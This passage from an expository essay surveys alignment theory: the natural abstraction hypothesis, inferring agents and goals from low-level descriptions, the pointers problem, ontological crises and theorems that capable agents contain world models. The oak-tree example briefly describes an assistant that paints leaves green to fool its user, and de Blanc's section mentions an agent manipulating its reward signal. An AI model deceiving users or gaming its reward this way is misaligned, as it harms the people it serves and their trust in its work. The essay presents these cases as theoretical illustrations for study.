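Even a perfect match in geometry would not show that two systems have the same concepts. Suppose a model places four animals according to size and danger, with a mouse at (0, 0), a cow at (1, 0), a wasp at (0, 1) and a tiger at (1, 1). Another model uses the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. Every distance is the same, so the two models get a perfect score on all the measures above. But the first model has a separate coordinate for danger, while both coordinates of the second mix danger with size. Changing one coordinate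 would therefore have different effects in the two models.

A mismatch in geometry is also weak evidence of different concepts. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, no two runs agreed closely on distances, however many examples they learned from. Each run's internal coordinates stayed stretched in a way set by its random starting point, and its output layer cancelled the effect. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The data and the task were the same, so the disagreement came from the training procedure.

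Shared data are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. People chose what to photograph, write about and put online, so the concepts shared by networks trained on this data may reflect those choices more than the world itself. Adding satellite images or medical scans would help, but people also chose the resolution, the instruments and the diagnostic categories. Most of the networks are also transformers, so some of their similarities may come from that design.

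A stronger test would compare systems that learn by acting and have different senses. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for models that predict the effects of actions.

### Whether the observer decides

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that when systems arrive at the same concepts, similarities between the systems explain nearly all of the agreement. A robot with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", whatever the world contains. A system with unlimited memory can treat each case separately and may need no abstractions at all. Goals also affect which concepts a system forms, even among systems with the same senses and limits.

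One critic illustrates the effect of goals with a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. Players move a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the 4 × 4 square in the middle. If both players must use short programs, A will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B will develop "rim" and "middle". The critic concludes that minds will share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems behave identically.

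Proponents reply with Wentworth's point that concepts can be natural even if not every mind uses them. A narrow or weak agent uses only some of the natural concepts available in its environment, and two agents with similar senses and goals will use more similar ones. A mind could in principle do without these concepts, but it would need enormous amounts of computation or data, so highly capable systems should end up using nearly all of them. Proponents also reply that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves, so A would have a reason to learn "rim" and "middle", and B to learn "top half" and "bottom half".

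The game is also a poor test of Wentworth's theory, because its pixels are arranged randomly at the start and do not affect one another. Seeing one part of the board gives no information about the rest, so the only natural latent is a constant. The example proves that goals can create concepts where the environment supplies none. A harder case for the theory would be one where capable agents with different goals ignored strong natural latents in their environment.

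The critic is right to ask what would refute the hypothesis. If any difference between two minds can count as a different selection from the same stock of concepts, then no difference can refute it. But Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are discrete is testable, because it implies that capable systems should not have many versions of "tree" with slightly different boundaries. The neighbour measures do not test this, because they compare the positions of items and do not look for boundaries between concepts.

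### Choices in the physics

Some critics extend the argument to physics, including the gas that Wentworth uses as his main example. To derive thermodynamics from the motion of molecules, someone must choose which molecular states to group together and make an assumption about the past, usually that the universe began with very low entropy. More generally, these critics describe physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales, each with its own objects and no smooth path to the next. If they are right, more data from more scales might produce several ontologies instead of one.

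The choice of scale matters, because an observer who could measure a gas and act on it within a billionth of a second would want to know how individual molecules were moving. But once the timescale and measurement precision are fixed, Wentworth's point that the gas leaves every observer with the same summary still holds.

This supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which concepts are natural relative to a scale and a kind of access to the world. Under this version, people may share many concepts with AI systems that work with the same objects over similar periods, but there is less reason to expect this of a system that works mainly at scales people rarely deal with.

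A more precise version would need a way to measure how much an agent's concepts change when its goal changes. One suggestion is to prove that small changes in a goal cause only small changes in concepts, and that only very contrived goals cause large ones. Another is to prove that an agent cannot pursue a goal much better than chance unless the goal can be stated in natural concepts. Either theorem would replace the vague phrase "a wide variety of minds" with a condition that researchers could check.

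### Humour, love and the dances of bees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours more when they involve a mind's own workings than when they describe the natural world. He would not be surprised if an AI had a separate concept for electrons, because they are part of the natural world that it has to predict. An AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because ease depends on the effort a mind makes, and an AI may have nothing like human effort.

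Humour and love depend on human reactions, but those reactions are part of the environment of any system that learns from human text. Jokes, reviews and accounts of people laughing contain information about what people find funny. Learning human concepts can therefore help a system predict people, even if it has no other use for those concepts.

An observer who learns a concept from outside can still get its boundary wrong. Some honeybees perform a round dance when food is within about 10 metres of the hive and a waggle dance when it is more than about 40 metres away. A biologist might translate the waggle dance as "food more than 40 metres away". One participant in the dispute suggests that the bees might instead respond to the effort of the flight. If they do, and the biologist has watched them only in calm weather, her translation will fit every case she has seen but fail in a strong wind.

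People can partly avoid this problem with each other because they react to things in similar ways. Someone who hears a new kind of joke can judge whether it is funny by their own reaction. An AI without that reaction has to extend the concept from past examples, and several extensions may fit them all. An AI that has learned from thousands of love stories might still be unable to tell whether a person's attachment to a chatbot counts as love. People disagree about that too, so some concepts may have no settled boundary for an AI to find.

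The published comparisons provide little evidence about such cases, because they mostly use photographs, captions and ordinary passages of text. A better test would give separately trained models unfamiliar situations that involve humour, love or fairness, and compare their judgments with those of people from several cultures. The situations would have to be new enough that the models could not repeat an opinion from their training data. Researchers would also need to check whether a model uses the concept when it chooses its actions, since it might predict human judgments accurately without doing so.

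## Finding agents, and what their goals refer to, in a low-level description

To test whether a system uses a concept when it chooses its actions, researchers first have to know which part of the system is choosing and what it is aiming at. This is usually clear for a person, but much less so for a bacterium, a market or a trained network. People describe all three as having beliefs and goals, but their low-level descriptions contain only chemical concentrations, trades or activations.

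### A bacterium that swims towards sugar

The AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by comparing the current sugar level with the recent past. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate. If the sugar level stays high, the number of phosphates drifts back to its baseline, so a high number means the level is rising and a low number means it is falling. The bacterium keeps swimming while the level rises, and when the level falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube.

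Biologists say a cell collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But their mathematical models of the cell are equations for how its chemistry changes over time, and biologists have no method for deriving the beliefs and goals they talk about from those equations.

John Wentworth once tried a very simple method, which was to look for a *naive Bayes model* in a set of differential equations developed from experiments on this swimming behaviour. A naive Bayes model infers a hidden cause from several clues that are independent once the cause is known. The conditions for matching the parts of such a model to the parts of the cell were linear equations, so he could solve them. But the solution was numerically unstable, which means that tiny changes in the inputs produced large changes in the result. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have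 the solution x = 1, y = 1, but if 2.001 is changed to 2.002, the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2.

Wentworth concluded that the match was badly underspecified. He describes the test in one paragraph, without data, so it is little evidence about bacteria, but it is better evidence that "a part of the system whose equations look like inference" is too loose a definition of a world model. He thinks people rely on further constraints when they see something as an agent, and he suggests two. The variables in the agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings, and the agent itself should be one of the structures that many minds would pick out as a thing. A theory of abstraction would make both constraints precise, and they would rule out many of the matches, though it is an open question whether they would leave only one.

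Financial markets show that a familiar definition of agency can also be too strict. Traders can't reliably extract money from an efficient market, and theorems suggest that a system nobody can exploit must act as if it maximised the average value of some *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and found a result showing that, in general, a market doesn't have one, because its preferences depend on its history.

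For example, suppose Ann always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one third in Google shares, while Ben does the reverse. Between them they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with four fifths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for 1.5 Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases but values them differently, so a search for parts of the world that maximise a utility function would miss the market. A theory of abstraction would not fix this, because the mistake is in the definition of an agent, not the choice of variables.

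### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even if we know where the agent is, its behaviour does not determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

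Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever it rains. The obvious explanation is that he wants to stay dry and plans sensibly. But at least three others fit everything he does:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever he wants.
- He wants to perform exactly the actions he performs, and he always picks the most rewarding one.
- He wants to avoid exactly those actions, and he always picks the least rewarding one.

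Watching him for longer would not help, since each explanation covers his behaviour in every possible situation. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They prove that this remedy fails. A few lines added to the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more can wrap the policy in one of the three forms above. Each of the three therefore has a program only slightly longer than that of the simplest explanation.

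The same argument applies to the true explanation. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation gets only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell a man who wants to stay dry from one who wants to get wet but always chooses the worst action for doing so, and an AI that guessed his goal wrong would work against him.

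The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the silly ones, because human biases are numerous and specific, and a correct account of the planner has to include their details. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

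People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, such as which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake.

Their proof covers only behaviour, but an engineer can also look inside a network. A system that stores a value for "dry" and uses it to compare plans differs from a table of reflexes, and changing the stored value would show which she has. A theory of abstraction would help her find that value. But even if she fully understood how an irrelevant number raises a bid for chocolate, she would still have to decide whether the higher bid expresses a preference or an error.

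### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set other prices if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

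Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

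The method needs a list of variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, which sets how it depends on the others: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the likely location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding all but one of the others fixed, and sees whether the remaining one responds. If it does, she runs two more tests:

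1. She stops the variable whose mechanism she changed from affecting anything else. If the response continues, the agent cares about that variable for its own sake.
2. She stops the responding variable from affecting anything. If the response disappears, it was a response to consequences.

A pair that passes both tests, such as the cheese and the mouse's choice, consists of a goal and a decision. The mouse's position fails the first test. The mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means of getting the cheese.

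Kenton and colleagues prove that the method labels every variable correctly under five demanding assumptions. For example, agents must choose optimally after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism in any way and make the agent aware of it. The method also has the drawback of merging a person and a robot into a single agent if they share a goal, as they do in a standard model of a helpful AI.

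The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. By this reasoning, a bacterium that would keep swimming towards sugar after sugar became poisonous is an agent only together with the evolution that produced it.

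The method has exposed a flaw in a safety argument. Designers had proposed that a recommender system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. But designers usually fit such a model to data about past users. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's behaviour. So the system still adapts to how it influences people, which the original diagram did not show.

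The method requires the experimenter to choose the variables first. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position passes both tests, and the method identifies being on a particular square as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. They also describe a common design for learning systems in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates their rewards. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they regard both models as accurate.

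They give sensible advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and set each one, and no value of one should rule out a value of another, so total cholesterol should not be listed beside LDL and HDL. But this advice is not a way to derive a list of variables from a description of atoms. A theory of abstraction that could supply such a list would fill the largest gap in the method, and the experimenter would then have a well-defined but laborious series of tests to run.

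### What counts as a copy

A theory of evolving agents needs to define reproduction, and therefore what counts as a copy. Wentworth would define a copying system as one that a wide variety of minds would recognise as making copies of itself, and would then check this answer by looking inside trained networks.

Natural latents suggest a more direct definition. When a bacterium divides, the two new cells differ in the position of nearly every molecule, but an observer could read almost the same genome from either. If most of what the cells have in common follows from the genome, then the genome is an approximate natural latent between them. The theory allows small errors, which leaves room for mutations.

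But a copy must be produced by the original as well as share information with it. Two newspapers share a front page because the same press printed both, and neither produced the other. An experimenter could test for production by altering a gene in a cell before it divides and looking for the change in its descendants. A boot's footprint also passes this test, since a different boot would leave a different print, but the print can't make further boots or prints by itself. A definition therefore also has to require that the copy can repeat the process. The theory of abstraction would supply the criterion of sameness, and causal models would supply the rest. A finished theory would probably come closer to solving this problem than any other in this section.

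### Wanting the tree itself to be healthy

Even after finding an agent and learning roughly what it wants, we still have to work out what its goals refer to in the low-level description. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People care about trees, cars and friends rather than quantum fields, and these are latent variables in their own models of the world. A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is, but the tree she has in mind is part of her model.

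For example, suppose Alice has an oak in another country and judges its health from a photograph. She thinks it is equally likely to be healthy or sick. A healthy oak looks green with probability 0.9 and a sick one with probability 0.2. If she sees green leaves, her probability that the oak is healthy rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and if she sees brown leaves, it falls to about 0.11. Her assistant can either water the tree, which raises its real chance of being healthy to 0.8, or paint the leaves green, which does nothing for its health. Alice doesn't know which the assistant has done.

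| Action | Real chance that the tree is healthy | Alice's average estimate after the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Water the tree | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Paint the leaves | 0.50 | 0.82 |

An assistant that tries to raise Alice's satisfaction, as calculated from her beliefs, will paint the leaves. To do what she wants, it has to find the thing in the world that her variable "the tree's health" stands for, even though its own model may describe the oak as cells, water pressure and sugars.

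Natural latents would help with this. The health of a real oak affects its leaves, bark, roots and growth, so an observer could estimate it from any of several parts. Once she knows the oak's health, learning about one part adds little to what she can predict about the others. Such a variable is likely to appear in both models, while "the leaves look green in the photograph" depends on a single part and is easy to distinguish from the oak's health. The translation theorem makes this exact, but only if Alice and the assistant make the same predictions, and they don't if the assistant knows far more plant biology than she does.

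Some of the problem would remain even with a perfect translation. If the oak is dying, the assistant could replace it overnight with a healthy one of the same size and shape. Alice's model contains one tree, and she has never had to distinguish it from an identical one. A theory of abstraction could identify two candidates for what she cares about, but Alice would have to choose between them.

Wentworth also sees the pointers problem as a source of evidence. Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually allow an agent's internal model to be anything. Requiring the model's variables to refer to real things would rule out many of the strange explanations these methods permit, including some that caused problems for the *E. coli* test.

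### When an agent's picture of the world changes

The same difficulty appears when a single agent learns that its model was wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

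Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it may give the agent an incentive to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a mixture of several. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)). To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate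 the result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had used the new model throughout. The two models should also predict similar observations. A computer searches for the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, the map sent each end to the matching end, the second square to the old second and the fourth square to the old third. The middle square had no counterpart, so the map divided it almost equally between the old second and third squares. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people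 would expect.

The answer would have been less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares. The same map would then give the new second square a value of about 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5, but a person in the agent's position might consider the middle square worthless, or just as good as the second. The map is chosen to keep the two models' predictions consistent, and that criterion doesn't take into account what the agent valued about the square.

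de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models. A further weakness is that the search returns the best available match even when the old concept referred to nothing. Someone who stops believing in ghosts should not transfer their concern for ghosts to whatever most resembles one.

Wentworth expects natural abstractions, such as temperature, to be stable when the lower-level description changes. Two chunks of a gas share the same temperature whether the physicist describes them with classical or quantum mechanics, so a goal stated in terms of what the chunks share would still apply after the change. The crisis in de Blanc's example comes from defining temperature through atoms. A theory of abstraction could therefore prevent many crises by identifying concepts that are safe to use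 in stating a goal. It would not help if the goal's concept has no counterpart in the better model or turns out to be two things.

### What capable agents must know

These problems all assume that an agent has a model of the world. Some researchers have doubted this, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 states only that some best controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial, but people often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

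Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more precise result about an agent that makes one decision. The decision does not affect the environment, but the agent's payoff depends on both. Someone then intervenes on the environment's variables and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent still chooses optimally after every intervention of a certain broad class, its choices determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all such decision problems, and the exceptions are finely tuned.

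The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on, and a switch may or may not control the lamp. The experimenter says that he will put the switch up and that, with probability r, he will also force the lamp on. Let P be the probability that the lamp is on when the switch is up and nobody forces it. The agent should guess "on" when

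r + (1 − r)P > 1/2.

If its guess changes from "off" to "on" when r reaches 0.375, then P = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. The experimenter repeats this with the switch down, this time forcing the lamp off with probability r. If the guess changes from "on" to "off" at 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)P = 0.5, so P is 0.8. The experimenter has therefore learned that the switch affects the lamp, and how strongly, without observing either.

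If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the experimenter still recovers an approximate causal model, though its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall and it may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. The most demanding assumption is that the agent chooses well after interventions on every relevant variable. They expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal less of the causal model.

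*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction that actions have no effect. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall, or else find an engineer". A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

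From the agent's policy alone, Richens and colleagues can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals it can't pursue together and observe which one it chooses. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door a hundred times and choose in advance whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. A competent robot switches from one goal to the other when k is close to the number of openings it should expect, so a switch near 30 indicates that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

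If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. An agent that fails much more often, with δ = 0.9, must still have a model accurate to about 0.03 at the greater depth. The bound is much weaker relative to P for rare events. If P is 0.001, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 51 could be wrong by 0.007, which is seven times P, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about unlikely transitions.

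The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goal at the next step, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. Those choices show which action is better, but not by how much.

The range of goals also matters. Suppose an agent with a single goal follows a fixed rule that assigns one of two actions to each of ten states. There are only 2^10 such rules, so the rule can provide at most 10 bits of information about the environment. A full table of transition probabilities contains 180 independent numbers (ten states, two actions and nine free probabilities for each state-action pair). An agent with one narrow goal can therefore do perfectly well while knowing very little about its environment.

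Wentworth calls results of this kind *selection theorems*, because they are about what will appear in any system that training or evolution has selected for success. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for more such theorems about agents that make decisions under uncertainty.

### A world model without concepts

The theorems are an answer to Brooks, at least for agents that can pursue many long-term goals. They establish that such an agent's policy contains the information in a world model. This gives engineers a reason to expect a world model in the network, but doesn't indicate where it is or what form it takes. A gigantic table that listed an action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorems, although no part of it represents anything. Probes have the same limitation, because decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

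They also take the variables as given. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, even in fields such as protein folding, where we can predict more than we understand. But the extracted model uses whatever variables the experimenter intervened on. If those are the positions of atoms, she will get a correct causal model of atoms, which is still a low-level description.

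The choice of states has a similar effect in the later theorem. Its goals include reaching any individual state, so an agent that abstracted away any distinction between states would be less competent. Most distinctions don't matter to the goals of real agents. Suppose a delivery robot only receives goals about rooms, and its chance of getting from one room to another does not depend on where in the room it is standing. The robot can succeed at every goal without knowing how its position within a room changes, so we cannot learn those changes from its behaviour. Bisimulation would merge all the positions in a room into one state, and the theorem would then apply to the smaller model.

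An agent therefore has to represent the world in more detail when its goals depend on finer distinctions. When those goals are known, engineers can often use the existing theory of state abstraction to find the smallest model that serves them. For a general agent whose goals nobody has listed, they would need to know in advance which distinctions a wide range of goals is likely to depend on. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly a description of those distinctions. If it were proved, these theorems would predict which concepts an agent has, rather than only how much it knows.
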